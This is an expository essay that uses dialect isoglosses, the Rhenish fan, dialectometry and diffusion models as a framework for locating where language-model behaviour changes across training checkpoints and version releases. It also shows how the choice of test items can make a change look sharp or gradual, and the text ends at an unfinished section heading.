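# Isoglosses and dialect continua as a model for boundaries between AI model versions

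## What are isoglosses, dialect continua and model checkpoints?

An isogloss is a line on a map that separates places using one variant of a linguistic feature, such as a word or a sound, from places using another. Dialectologists, who study how a language varies by region, have drawn these lines since the nineteenth century. The lines for different features often follow different paths, and *Dialect areas and dialect continua* (2002) records a long-standing disagreement over whether dialects are distinct areas or shade into one another. Developers and users of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem. A model exists in a long series of slightly different versions, some saved during training and some published under new names, and new skills and habits appear somewhere along the series. Dialectologists plot every feature separately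 and then look for a common boundary, and the same procedure may help to find where a model changed.

### The line through Benrath

A well-known German isogloss separates two forms of the verb "to make". Speakers of traditional dialects say *maken* in the north and *machen* further south, with the consonant that ends the Scottish word *loch*. The line runs from Aachen, near the Belgian border, to around Frankfurt an der Oder, near the Polish border. Linguists call it the Benrath line because it crosses the Rhine at Benrath, now part of Düsseldorf. *High and Low German*, an introduction to the dialects that German settlers brought to Wisconsin, uses it as the border between Low German and High German.

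The *k* is the older sound. Between roughly the third and the ninth century, the southern dialects replaced it in words like this one and changed several other consonants, while the northern dialects mostly did not. These changes stopped at different places, so no single line describes them all. The line between *ik* and *ich* ("I") lies somewhat north of Benrath, and the line between *Appel* and *Apfel* ("apple") lies further south, at Speyer. A traveller going up the Rhine meets *ich* first, then *machen*, and *Apfel* last, although linguists traditionally attribute all three to a single sound shift.

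Speech near such a line is also more mixed than the map shows. Kabatek (2023), in *What is an isogloss?*, points out that a speaker living north of the apple line may say *Appel* to friends and *Apfel* on a formal occasion, or even use both in one utterance. Fieldworkers traditionally set the formal variant aside and map the form they consider most authentic, so the line's sharpness comes partly from their choice. Listeners today may not hear the boundary at all. *The Benrath Line in the 21st century*, a perception study, asked 80 listeners from both sides of the line in northern Hesse to identify where recorded speakers from the same areas came from. In the preliminary results, the listeners recognised their own regional accent but could not reliably place the others. The recordings were of near-standard speech, though, so they are much better evidence of whether the old border survives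 in everyday talk than of where *maken* used to end.

The word "isogloss" has a shifting meaning of its own. August Bielenstein, who studied the dialects of Latvia, coined it in 1892 on the model of "isotherm", Alexander von Humboldt's name for a line of equal temperature. Kabatek, who credits the observation to the linguist Hans Goebl, separates three senses:

- the dividing line, as at Benrath;
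- the area that the line encloses, so that the whole *machen* territory is an isogloss;
- a feature that two or more languages share, such as the articles found in Greek, Romance and Germanic languages.

The last sense comes from Indo-European studies and needs no line on a map. The comparison with language models uses only the dividing line.

### Bundles and chains

One isogloss is weak evidence of a dialect boundary, because any word can have its own history. Dialectologists therefore look for a bundle, several isoglosses that run close together. The La Spezia–Rimini line across northern Italy, which traditionally separates Western from Eastern Romance, is a bundle. Kabatek shows that on a detailed map it consists of several separate lines, each marking a difference in sound or word-form.

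*Spatial evolution of human dialects* (2017), a mathematical model of how variants spread, illustrates the same idea with a traveller who notices a boundary only after crossing many isoglosses within a short distance. Isoglosses can be more or less densely packed, so a boundary is a matter of degree. In the model, one imaginary nation has distinct dialect areas, while the other has mostly gradual variation with two indistinct city dialects, largely because its coastline has no narrow points where isoglosses would gather.

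That gradual variation is a dialect continuum, a chain of varieties in which neighbours differ little and differences add up with distance. In *Dialectology*, Chambers and Trudgill describe a journey through villages lettered A to Z. People from A understand the speech of B very well, F quite well, M only with considerable difficulty, and Z not at all, yet people in adjacent villages always understand each other. Rural dialects form such a chain from the coast of Portugal to the south of Italy, even though standard Portuguese and standard Italian are not really mutually intelligible.

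Where a chain of dialects has no natural break, the names given to its parts often depend on politics. Southern Sweden belonged to Denmark until 1658, and people regarded its dialects as Danish. Chambers and Trudgill report that about forty years after the Swedish conquest, the same dialects were generally considered Swedish, although the speech itself had not changed.

### How one model comes to have many versions

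A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. Every step yields a slightly different model, and from time to time the developers save a copy, called a checkpoint. Commercial developers rarely publish their checkpoints, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released all the intermediate checkpoints of a model family in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

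Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing time. The model processes web pages, academic papers and code, and each step makes it a little better at predicting the next token. The smaller Olmo 3 trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which took between 1.4 and 1.5 million steps. Two much shorter stages followed, one using 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, and the other using 50 billion tokens with many long documents.

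The result is a base model, which continues text but does not behave like an assistant. Post-training changes that, commonly in three stages. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) defines supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as training the model to imitate example dialogues. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it answers problems whose solutions a program can check, and training makes the kinds of answer that pass more likely.

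Each stage normally starts from the endpoint of the one before, so the checkpoints form a chain much like the lettered villages. Researchers can save checkpoints at short intervals along this chain. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the later stages of a small OLMo 2 model, starting from a published checkpoint at step 1,907,359 of pretraining. It saved a copy every 1,000 updates during mid-training and SFT, every 500 during DPO, and every 200 steps during each of two RLVR stages.

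Training can also split into branches that later merge. Ettinger and colleagues ran the mid-training of their larger model twice in parallel and merged the results. At the SFT stage they tried four learning rates (settings for how large each adjustment is) side by side. From their base models they developed a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, an Instruct version, which answers directly, and an RL-Zero version, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Two models with "Olmo 3" in their names may therefore be on different branches, with neither trained from the other.

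Anyone who has the weights can add a branch by making a fine-tune, which is a model produced by training an existing one further on a smaller, chosen dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to do this that uses fewer computing resources, because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It replaces a square grid of weights W, which has d rows and d columns, with W + BA, where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many.

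Fine-tunes can also have nearly identical training data. Laubrock compared fine-tunes whose training data differed only by 2,000 added examples, each a news text correctly labelled as human- or AI-written. The additions improved the model's authorship judgments on newspaper and textbook texts but inverted them on chat messages, so that the model tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI ones. This small change in the data moved two closely related behaviours in opposite directions, which is a good reason to map them separately. The dose of one kind of example is its share of the fine-tuning dataset.

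A release is a checkpoint that a developer publishes or serves under a version name. A new name doesn't necessarily mark a break in training. After Olmo 3 Think 32B came out, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. People placed the boundary between "3" and "3.1" on a continuous chain, as they did the one between Danish and Swedish. Unlike the dialects of southern Sweden, though, the weights did keep changing. Outsiders see only the releases of most commercial models, like a surveyor who can visit villages A, M and Z but none in between.

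### Laying one map over the other

The terms of the two fields line up as follows.

| On a dialect map | In a series of model versions |
|---|---|
| Surveyed place | Checkpoint |
| Linguistic feature, such as the verb "to make" | Test item: one question or task put to every model |
| Variant, such as *maken* or *machen* | Response, such as a right or a wrong answer |
| Isogloss | Crossing point: where the probability of a given response passes one half |
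| Bundle | Many items changing together |
| Dialect continuum | Chain of checkpoints whose items change at scattered points |

This mapping is a proposal. No published study appears to have drawn isoglosses across model versions, and the closest work uses other concepts. *Beyond "AI Language"* (Rudnicka and Juzek, 2026) treats each model's output as an idiolect, meaning one person's habits of expression. Given the same prompts, six recent models used contractions such as "don't" at rates ranging from just over 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words. *PhyloLM* (2024) takes the family tree from biology and infers from models' outputs how closely they are related. In a test on five models of known descent, the method recovered the tree correctly except for the position of its root. Both studies compare whole models, whereas an isogloss would mark where a single behaviour changes.

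Let p(t) be the probability that a checkpoint saved after t steps gives a stated response to one item. The crossing point is the step at which p(t) passes 0.5. The transition width is the number of steps p(t) takes to rise from a low value to a high one, such as from 0.1 to 0.9. Two items can cross at the same step but have different widths, for example if one changes over 10,000 steps and the other over 50.

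A bundle forms where the crossing points of many items fall close together, whatever their widths. Suppose that 100 items change during a run of 10,000 steps. If their crossing points were spread evenly, any stretch of 500 steps would contain about five of them, and the result would be a continuum even if each item flipped abruptly. If 60 fell within one such stretch, they would form a bundle.

Like Humboldt's isotherm, and unlike Bielenstein's isogloss, the crossing point is defined on a measurable scale. Kabatek reports a recurrent criticism of the linguistic term, that a line between dialects has no external, measurable scale behind it, unlike a line of equal temperature or pressure. Researchers can compute a model's probabilities or estimate them from repeated answers, so "one half" has an exact meaning, though using it as the boundary is still a convention. A training run is also a single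 sequence of checkpoints, so the isogloss becomes a point on that sequence instead of a line on a map.

One question is whether changes cluster. If many crossing points fall within a short stretch of training, it makes sense to speak of a boundary between the model before and the model after. If they are scattered, "the new version" is a convenient label for a section of a continuum, and a user who cares about one behaviour has to look up that behaviour. In the two models for which Laubrock had checkpoints from every stage, the shift in how well the answers separated human from AI texts occurred during SFT. This locates one isogloss, but many more would be needed to show that changes cluster in a bundle.

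How sharp a change looks may also depend on the test. In *Transitions*, a later chapter of their textbook, Chambers and Trudgill (1998) observe that an isogloss stays sharp only while the linguist looks at one question and counts one response to it. If the linguist combines several questions or accepts more than one answer, variability appears and the line vanishes. Anyone who tests a language model makes the same choices when picking the test items and the scoring rule, which turns the model's output into a number. Exact match, for example, gives a point only for an answer identical to the expected one, while another rule records the probability of the right answer. A gradual change in the model could look sudden under the first rule and gradual under the second.

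## How do dialectologists tell a boundary from a continuum?

Dialectologists draw many isoglosses on one map and look at how closely the lines run together, but they have never fully agreed on what such a map proves. In 1874 the Italian linguist Graziadio Isaia Ascoli proposed a new dialect group, Franco-Provençal, for an area around Lyon, Geneva and the western Alps where speech shares some features with northern French and others with Provençal. Two French philologists, Paul Meyer and Gaston Paris, replied that dialects in this sense do not exist, because each feature has its own area, the areas rarely coincide, and anyone who groups dialects has to choose which features count. Meyer saw "a high degree of arbitrariness" in that choice (Kabatek's translation). Ascoli answered that a dialect is a particular combination of features, none of which has to be unique to it.

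Paris later described the popular speech of France as a vast tapestry whose colours blend into one another everywhere, with no real limit between north and south. Le Dû, in *Après la collecte, l’interprétation*, considers the motive ideological. After France lost a war to Prussia in 1871, Paris was contradicting German scholarship by denying that the country had two linguistic halves. His claim could still be right, and dialectologists could test it with maps.

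The *Linguistic Atlas of France*, published from 1902, supplied maps in which to look for dialect boundaries. *The Patterning of Dialect Areas*, a chapter of the handbook *Studies in Area Linguistics*, describes two attempts to find them. In one, from 1924, Karl Ettmayer chose 98 words with a clear regional pattern in the north-east from the first 284 maps and drew all their isoglosses on one sheet. Prominent bundles of isoglosses separated a fairly uniform region, stretching from Paris and Orléans to Champagne, from a very diverse periphery in Picardy, Belgium and Lorraine. This is evidence against an even continuum, although Ettmayer had left out the words without a clear pattern.

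In 1949, Robert Hall re-examined Franco-Provençal by mapping eight sound changes of northern French, using seven to fourteen words for each. No sound change had a single boundary line, because each had spread word by word and stopped at different places for different words. Together, the lines showed a uniform north, a relatively uniform south and a broad transition zone across central France. Hall concluded that Franco-Provençal was only the eastern part of that zone. However, all eight features were northern innovations, so his test could not detect features found only in Franco-Provençal.

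In 1955 Eugenio Coseriu argued that linguists first record where people use each feature, and only then construct a dialect as a system of isoglosses laid over speech that still varies. Dialects, he wrote, "are not things but abstractions". A linguist can therefore deny that two dialects have a sharp border without denying that there are two, although the dispute had treated these as the same claim.

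Kabatek defends the isogloss itself with a similar argument, which distinguishes three levels: what people say, which varies continuously; how a linguist interprets each utterance, which may be unclear; and the categories, which are discrete. English *going to* once expressed only movement and now also expresses the future. Some sentences fall between the two meanings, but movement and future remain separate categories. In the same way, the use of *Appel* may fade over many kilometres while *Appel* and *Apfel* remain two forms. This argument makes discrete lines compatible with gradual data, but it doesn't settle where a line should go or whether the lines for different features will coincide, which Paris and Meyer had disputed.

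### The isotherm objection

The objection that an isogloss, unlike an isotherm, isn't based on a measurable scale raises two practical difficulties. Researchers have to decide whether an intermediate vowel counts as one variant or the other, and speakers, unlike air, react to the person measuring them.

Kabatek gives an example from Galicia, in north-western Spain, where some people pronounce *g* with a breathy or rasping sound that others look down on. Fieldworkers had interviewed a man for hours without hearing it, but as they left, he said goodbye with *hasta luegho*. They extended the interview and discovered that people there used the sound quite systematically, but had avoided it in front of visitors from the university. If he hadn't used it then, the fieldworkers might have put the village on the wrong side of the line.

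Kabatek accepts that isoglosses differ from isotherms, and attributes the difference to language itself, which is a capacity in people's minds that linguists can observe only through its products. A more practical reply is that a survey of several people in each place does provide a scale, which is the share who use a given variant. The line where that share passes one half is about as well defined as an isotherm, at least for one feature and one survey. The objection is harder to answer for a whole dialect, because nobody knows how to weigh a difference in vowels against a difference in verb endings.

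### The Rhenish fan

Near the Rhine, eight isoglosses from the sound shift described earlier and from related changes spread out like the ribs of a fan. These are seven of them, from north to south.

| Line | Northern form | Southern form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uerdingen | *ik* | *ich* | I |
| Benrath | *maken* | *machen* | make |
| Eifel | *Dorp* | *Dorf* | village |
| (no common name) | *up* | *uf* | on |
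| Bacharach | *dat* | *das* | that |
| Speyer | *Appel* | *Apfel* | apple |
| Germersheim | *Pund* | *Pfund* | pound |

Benrath and Speyer are more than 200 kilometres apart, so someone walking south would have trouble saying where one dialect ended. Further east the lines partly merge. *Spatial evolution of human dialects* cites the linguist Leonard Bloomfield's 1933 description of a bundle that starts at the old eastern edge of the German-speaking area and runs roughly westward until its lines spread apart about 40 kilometres before the Rhine. Someone crossing the bundle in the east would meet several of the same changes close together and notice a border.

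The features are the same in both places, so whether they form a boundary depends on where the walker crosses them. Whether there is a boundary between Low and High German therefore has no single answer for the whole line.

Ferdinand Wrede, who directed the German national dialect atlas, drew each major boundary along a single isogloss. He used *ik*/*ich* to separate Low from High German, where other linguists use *maken*/*machen*. The choice hardly matters where the two lines run close together, but at the Rhine they are some 25 kilometres apart. *The Patterning of Dialect Areas* describes Wrede's chosen features as trivial in themselves. They are useful only to the extent that other isoglosses follow the same course.

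Many other borders are sharp in some stretches and blurred in others. Karl Bohnenberger mapped about three dozen isoglosses around Swabia, in south-western Germany. On the Bavarian side, they followed the river Lech closely in the north and the south but spread out along its middle course. No isogloss ran all the way round, so he picked a representative line for each stretch and admitted that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. In Italy, the northern dialects end quite abruptly at the crest of the Apennines, while central dialects change to southern ones across a wide belt between Ancona and the coast south of Rome.

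### Measuring distance over many words

Drawing isoglosses becomes impractical with hundreds of features. In the early 1970s Jean Séguy, who worked on the dialects of Gascony, introduced dialectometry, which replaces the lines with a table of distances between every pair of places. The simplest distance is the share of features on which two places differ, which amounts to counting the isoglosses between them.

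A finer measure, the edit distance or Levenshtein distance, compares pronunciations sound by sound. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. A program computes it by filling in a grid, shown here for *ik* and *ich*.

| | (empty) | i | c | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(empty)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **i** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **k** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

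Each cell gives the distance between the parts of the two words read so far. To fill a cell, the program takes the smallest of three numbers: the cell above plus 1 (a deletion), the cell to the left plus 1 (an insertion), and the cell above and to the left, plus 1 only if the two letters differ. The last cell gives the distance between the whole words, which is 2 because *k* is replaced with *c* and *h* is added. Dialectologists normally use phonetic transcriptions, in which *ch* is one sound, so the distance falls to 1. Averaging these distances over all the words in a survey gives one number for each pair of places.

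The next step is often clustering. The usual method joins the two closest places into a group, recalculates the distances, joins the next closest pair, and continues until everything belongs to one tree. The seven lines of the fan are enough for a small example. Kleve lies north of all of them, Cologne south of two, Trier south of three and Frankfurt am Main south of five. The number of lines between each pair is:

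| | Cologne | Trier | Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleve | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cologne | | 1 | 3 |
| Trier | | | 2 |

Cologne and Trier join first, at a distance of 1. Their average distance from Kleve is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and from Frankfurt (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, so the second step is a tie. One more word that set only Kleve apart would put Cologne and Trier in a southern group with Frankfurt, and one that set only Frankfurt apart would put them in a northern group with Kleve. The program would draw a tidy tree either way, because clustering always produces groups, even from a perfectly even continuum. It would do the same with a series of model checkpoints.

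### Kessler's Irish study

Kessler's *Computational dialectology in Irish Gaelic* (1995) tested how far such methods could replace the tedious work of finding isoglosses by hand. The data came from a 1958 atlas covering 86 places in Ireland, seven in Scotland and one on the Isle of Man. Most of the speakers were over seventy and had not spoken Irish since their youth. Kessler used the first 51 concepts, found 3,337 features on which places differed, and calculated distances from them as a benchmark. Kessler then checked how well quicker measures agreed with it.

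| Measure of distance | Correlation with the isogloss count |
|---|---|
| Edit distance, every change costs 1 | .95 |
| Edit distance weighted by similarity of sounds, all words | .92 |
| The same, only where both places use the same word | .91 |
| Whether the words have the same root | .85 |
| Whether the words match in all their parts | .84 |

The crudest edit distance agreed best with the benchmark, even though it counts the difference between two slightly different *t* sounds as equal to the difference between a *t* and a vowel. Kessler suspects that the weighted version did worse because its weights were arbitrary. The test also favoured methods that compare sounds, because the benchmark had 3,337 features from only 51 concepts, and most of those features must have been small differences in pronunciation.

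The groups were less dependable than the isogloss distances they were based on, because they changed with the grouping method. Joining places from the bottom up separated Scotland and the Isle of Man from Ireland. Dividing the map from the top down put Scotland, Man, Munster and most of Connacht on one side and nearly all of Ulster on the other.

To choose between the bottom-up and top-down divisions, Kessler calculated each place's average distance *a* from its own group and *b* from the other group. Each place's score is 1 − *a*/*b* if *a* is smaller, and *b*/*a* − 1 otherwise, so 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means the place could belong to either group. The bottom-up division averaged 0.35 and the top-down one 0.29. Neither average is close to 1, as one would expect where dialects change gradually from place to place.

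Within Ireland, the bottom-up method found Ulster, Connacht and Munster, the three dialects that everyone recognises, whether it used isoglosses or edit distances. Manx joined Scottish Gaelic under one measure and Irish under the other, with a score below 0.06 both times. The low score was thus a sign that the variety did not clearly belong anywhere. Subdivisions within the provinces were also unstable, which Kessler attributed to the small number of concepts.

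Dunn (2021), in *Finding Variants for Construction-Based Dialectometry*, notes that there is no known right answer to check a set of clusters against. Dunn instead starts with assumed regions, trains a program to recognise them from the grammatical constructions in texts, and tests it on texts it has not seen. The program distinguished varieties of English with high accuracy. This is good evidence that the regions differ, but it can't establish a boundary, because a program could also learn to tell apart the two ends of a continuum.

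### How many words are enough?

Kessler cites Séguy's figure of about a hundred concepts for general work. Researchers can also check their own sample. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic borrowed from psychological testing, measures how consistently the words rank the distances between places. For *n* words it is

α = *n r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) *r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between the distances from one word and those from another. If *r* is 0.1, so that any single word is a poor guide, ten words give an alpha of 0.53, 51 words give 0.85 and 100 give 0.92. Many weak indicators can add up to a reliable average.

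A high alpha does not guarantee stable groups, since a tiny change in distance can break a tie like the one between Kleve and Frankfurt. To test the groups' stability, researchers can use the bootstrap. They draw a new list of the same length from the original words, allowing repeats, and run the clustering again. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and count how often each boundary appears. A boundary that appears in nearly every run does not depend on a few particular words.

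Resampling cannot correct for a kind of feature that the survey left out. Galician and Portuguese have historically had almost the same grammar and vocabulary, so a distance based on words would put them close together. Kabatek notes that their rhythms differ so much that speakers from Galicia and Lisbon do not recognise each other's speech as their own. Dialectometry adds features up, but the total does not show which ones matter to speakers.

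Dialectologists can also skip the groups and plot linguistic distance against geographic distance. The usual result, Séguy's curve, rises quickly at first and then flattens. A smooth rise suggests a continuum, and a jump between neighbouring places suggests a boundary. *Borders and language* (2019) calls Heeringa and Nerbonne's measurements along a chain of Dutch villages the most rigorous test of the continuum so far, and reports that they confirmed its main principles. Tuscany is an exception, because pronunciation there correlates unusually weakly with distance and some remote areas sound alike. The correlation is stronger within about 40 kilometres of Florence, possibly because an innovation spread outward from the city.

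### Fitting a slope to each transition

Averages over many words hide how any single word changes. Gradient models start with one feature and the share of people who use it in each place, and fit a curve along a route across the map. The classic isogloss predicts a step, from nearly everyone to nearly no one. A rival idea, the inclined plane, predicts a steady decline from one end of the territory to the other. The logistic curve covers the cases in between:

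*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *x*₀))).

Here *x*₀ is the location of the line, where the share reaches one half, and *k* is the steepness. The share goes from 10% to 90% over a distance of about 4.4/*k*, which measures how sharp the line is. The location and this distance correspond directly to the crossing point and transition width of a test item during training.

The *Syntactic Atlas of German-speaking Switzerland* suits this method because it covers 383 places with a median of seven respondents each. Four of its questions concerned the equivalent of "in order to", for which speakers mainly use *für* in the south-west and *zum* in the north-east. The answers to one question changed abruptly along one route, while the answers to another changed gradually along a different route. In general, most of the change took place in a limited zone with flatter stretches on both sides, so neither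 the step nor the inclined plane fitted well.

The size of that zone depended on its definition. Under one rule, the zone was made up of the places where both variants fell below 62.5%, and the abrupt case had no transition zone. Under another, the zone started where the share began to drop steeply, and the abrupt case had a short, very steep one. Whether a border looks sharp also depends on scale. Exceptions to the *Appel*/*Apfel* line occur up to about 30 kilometres away, which makes it a sharp border on a map of Germany but would make it a blurred one in Switzerland.

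### Why lines move, bundle and fan out

All these methods describe a map without explaining it. The mathematician James Burridge, in *Spatial evolution of human dialects*, asked what would happen if people simply copied their neighbours. In the model, people talk mostly to others who live within a typical range σ, about 5 to 15 kilometres in Britain. They hear more from densely populated places because more people live there, and older conversations gradually lose their influence. They also conform. If *m* is the share of one of two variants in a speaker's memory, the speaker uses it with frequency

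*p* = *m*^β / (*m*^β + (1 − *m*)^β).

With β = 1, people repeat what they have heard in the same proportions, and every variant eventually spreads evenly across the country. Dialects need β above 1. If 60% of what someone remembers is *Appel*, that person says *Appel* 61% of the time when β is 1.1 and 69% of the time when β is 2. Over many conversations, even the smaller bias makes local majorities grow.

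Three effects follow for the isoglosses:

- Curved lines straighten. A speaker at the tip of a bulge is surrounded mostly by people who use the other variant, and switches to it.
- Cities push lines away. Someone living on a line at the edge of a city hears mostly city people and adopts their form, so the line moves out into the countryside.
- Lines settle at right angles to a coast or other border, which makes them slide into bays and estuaries. Real bundles end at the Wash in eastern England and at the Gironde estuary in France.

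Together these effects could explain the Rhenish fan. Burridge simulated a rectangular territory with an indentation at each end and a group of cities near one indentation, and ran the simulation ten times from random speech. The isoglosses gathered at the indentation away from the cities and spread out around the cities. The simulation shows that copying and geography could produce a fan, but Burridge designed the territory to resemble the real one. Political history may also have contributed, since dialect borders elsewhere often follow the borders of old states and dioceses.

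The model also predicts the width of a transition, about 1.8σ/√(β − 1), which increases with the range of contact, σ, and decreases with the strength of conformity, β. With σ = 10 kilometres and β = 1.1, the width is 57 kilometres, close to the roughly 60-kilometre transition between northern and southern English pronunciations of words like *butter*. This agreement doesn't test the model, because Burridge used the 60 kilometres to estimate β.

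Séguy's curve comes out of the same assumptions. For an evenly spread population and features with two variants each, the expected share of differences between places *r* kilometres apart, after time *t*, is

*L* = ½ [1 − (2/π) arcsin(exp(−*r*² / (2βσ²*t*)))].

The difference between two places starts at zero, rises almost in a straight line with distance, and levels off at one half, because two unrelated places will agree on half of all two-way choices by chance. It depends on distance *r* and time *t* only through *r*/√*t*, so after four times as long, places must be twice as far apart to show the same difference. A young or recently disrupted landscape therefore looks like a continuum, with isoglosses tangled in no order, and bundles form only if people stay put for long enough.

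Burridge tested the model by simulating twenty features across Great Britain and clustering the results. The resulting areas matched 68% of the linguist Peter Trudgill's map of England's future dialects, compared with about 45% for random divisions into the same number of areas. Weighted by population, the figures were 82% and 49%. The model clearly does better than chance, but the test compared it with one expert's forecast, not with recorded speech.

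Burridge (2025), in *Statistical field theory for dialectology*, fitted a later version of the model to data from a US online survey with nearly 100,000 responses. The estimates support the claims that lines straighten and that dense populations push them away. This version adds a term for anything that favours one variant, such as prestige. Without limits, that term could fit almost any map, so Burridge restricted how quickly it could vary across space and time.

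The 2017 model treats every feature as independent, so features bundle only because the same geography acts on each. Kabatek describes a case that doesn't fit this. In Swiss German, a pronunciation that turns *l* into a vowel has long been spreading from Bern, and some linguists expected it to take over one area after another. So far it has stopped at the borders of prominent dialects such as those of Zurich and Basel. Kabatek attributes this to speakers avoiding features they associate with a dialect they consider foreign. If that is right, an existing bundle can stop new isoglosses from crossing it and grow stronger as a result.

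## How does the choice of test items shape a boundary?

Ettmayer and Hall each selected words for their maps of France, and their selections affected which boundaries could appear. A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be in a test of language models.

### The crossing-point model

Suppose that the probability of a correct answer to item *i* after *t* training steps is

*p*ᵢ(*t*) = Φ((*t* − *t*ᵢ)/*w*).

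Φ is the normal cumulative curve, which is S-shaped and gives the share of a bell-shaped distribution lying below a given point. Since Φ(0) is one half, *t*ᵢ is the item's crossing point. The transition width is set by *w*. Φ equals 10% at −1.28 and 90% at 1.28, so the item takes 2.56*w* steps to get from one to the other. To keep the algebra simple, every item has the same *w*.

Suppose the crossing points of all the items follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, which we call the spread. A small spread means a bundle, and a large one means a continuum. We can then derive the average score in three steps.

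1. Φ(*x*) is the probability that *Z*, a random number from the standard normal distribution, is at most *x*. The probability of a correct answer to item *i* therefore equals the probability that *t*ᵢ + *wZ* ≤ *t*.
2. Averaging over items is like picking one at random. Its crossing point is μ + *sY*, where *Y* is another standard normal number, independent of *Z*. The average score is the probability that μ + *sY* + *wZ* ≤ *t*.
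3. The sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and their variances add, so *sY* + *wZ* has variance *s*² + *w*².

The average score is therefore

*A*(*t*) = Φ((*t* − μ)/√(*w*² + *s*²)).

This curve has the same shape as a single item's curve, but it takes 2.56√(*w*² + *s*²) steps to rise from 10% to 90%. It is steep only if each item changes quickly and the items change together. Chambers and Trudgill's remark that an isogloss vanishes when a linguist combines several questions applies when *s* is large.

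Multiple-choice questions add a floor to the average score. With four options, random guessing gets about a quarter right, so the average becomes ¼ + ¾*A*(*t*). With two options, the floor is one half, so the crossing point has to be redefined as the midpoint between floor and ceiling, which is 75%.

### One model, two boundaries

Take *w* = 50 steps, and compare a broad test with one whose items all cross at about the same time.

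| Items | Spread *s* | Steps from 10% to 90% | Gain in the 100 steps around μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single item | 0 | 128 | 68 points |
| Selected items | 20 | 138 | 65 points |
| Broad set | 500 | 1,288 | 8 points |

With the same model and training, the selected items show a sharp boundary, with a rise over about 140 steps, while the broad set shows gradual improvement over about 1,290 steps.

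The selected items would be easy to find. Among 1,000 items with a spread of 500 steps, about 56 cross within 35 steps of μ, and their spread is about 20. Another 34 cross within 35 steps of μ + 500. A tester who used those 34 would find an equally sharp boundary 500 steps later.

This can happen unintentionally. Questions written from one template tend to depend on the same skill and may all change at once. Designers also select questions by difficulty. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) describes building harder versions of tests that models have nearly solved, using the harder questions. Suppose a designer discards every question in the broad set that crosses before μ. At step μ, the model scores 50% on the full set and 3% on the remaining questions. After 500 more steps, it scores 84% and 68%. The harder test shows a gain of 65 points instead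 of 34 because it leaves out the half of the questions that had little room to improve.

The average alone is not enough to distinguish *w* from *s*. Each item in the broad set changes quickly, but the crossing points are far apart. If each item took ten times as long to change (*w* = 500) and the crossing points lay ten times closer together (*s* = 50), the average would follow exactly the same curve.

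Asking the model each item repeatedly can distinguish the two cases, even at a single checkpoint. If the items are sharp and scattered, then at step μ only about 10% of them have a probability of a correct answer between 0.1 and 0.9. The model gets each of the others either almost always right or almost always wrong. If the items are slow and bundled, it gives a mix of right and wrong answers to practically all of them. The Swiss atlas allows the same distinction because it has answers from several people in each place.

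### Do real items behave this way?

The closest real data come from the prediction of single tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and recorded its loss on each token of a fixed validation text during training. Loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the token that comes next in the text. A token's loss typically stayed flat, dropped within a fairly short stretch of training, and levelled off again. In repeated runs with different random seeds, the same token's loss dropped at about the same point in training.

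Wang and colleagues fitted an S-curve to each token, with its own centre and width. The centres differed far more than the shapes of the drops. When they gave every token the same average drop but kept its own centre, they still reproduced how fast the whole model improved at each point. This supports two parts of the crossing-point model, the shared *w* and the large influence of the spread.

Many tokens crossed early and progressively fewer crossed later, with a long tail, which doesn't support a normal distribution. The formula for *A*(*t*) therefore wouldn't fit this average. For any distribution of crossing points, however, the slope of the average is still that distribution blurred by the transition of a single item. The normal case is convenient because the blurring just adds *w*² to *s*².

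Test questions, which are larger units than tokens, also seem to cross in a fairly regular order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, gave 91 simple tasks to models from four families, using about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each model's training. For each task, they recorded the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%. Copying a word came early in every model, followed by tasks such as capitalizing letters, then by translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Tasks that chain several operations tended to come last. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the two models' orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means identical orders.

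A test made of chained tasks will therefore usually put the boundary later than a test of copying, whichever model is tested. But this agreement between models depends on how crossing is defined. It dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues replaced the fixed 80% threshold with a fraction of each model's own best score. They suspect that a weak model can reach most of its best score early while still doing the task badly.

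### What a mixed test can hide

A broad test makes false boundaries less likely, but it can also hide a real one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items cross together near μ with a spread of 20, while the other 950 have a spread of 500. The 50 take 138 steps to go from 10% to 90%. Over those steps, they add 4 points to the average and the others add 10, for a total gain of 14 points, compared with 11 on a fully scattered test. Someone who saw only the average would probably miss the difference. If another 50 items got worse at the same time, the two changes would cancel out.

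In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), researchers tested one small model on visual puzzles at 20 checkpoints during ten passes through its training data, using 20 unseen puzzles from each task family. Accuracy rose in 164 families, fell in one and stayed at zero in 11. Some families went from failure to high accuracy between checkpoints half a pass apart, which the average curve did not show. The test counted only exact matches, which may have made these changes look more abrupt.

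### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

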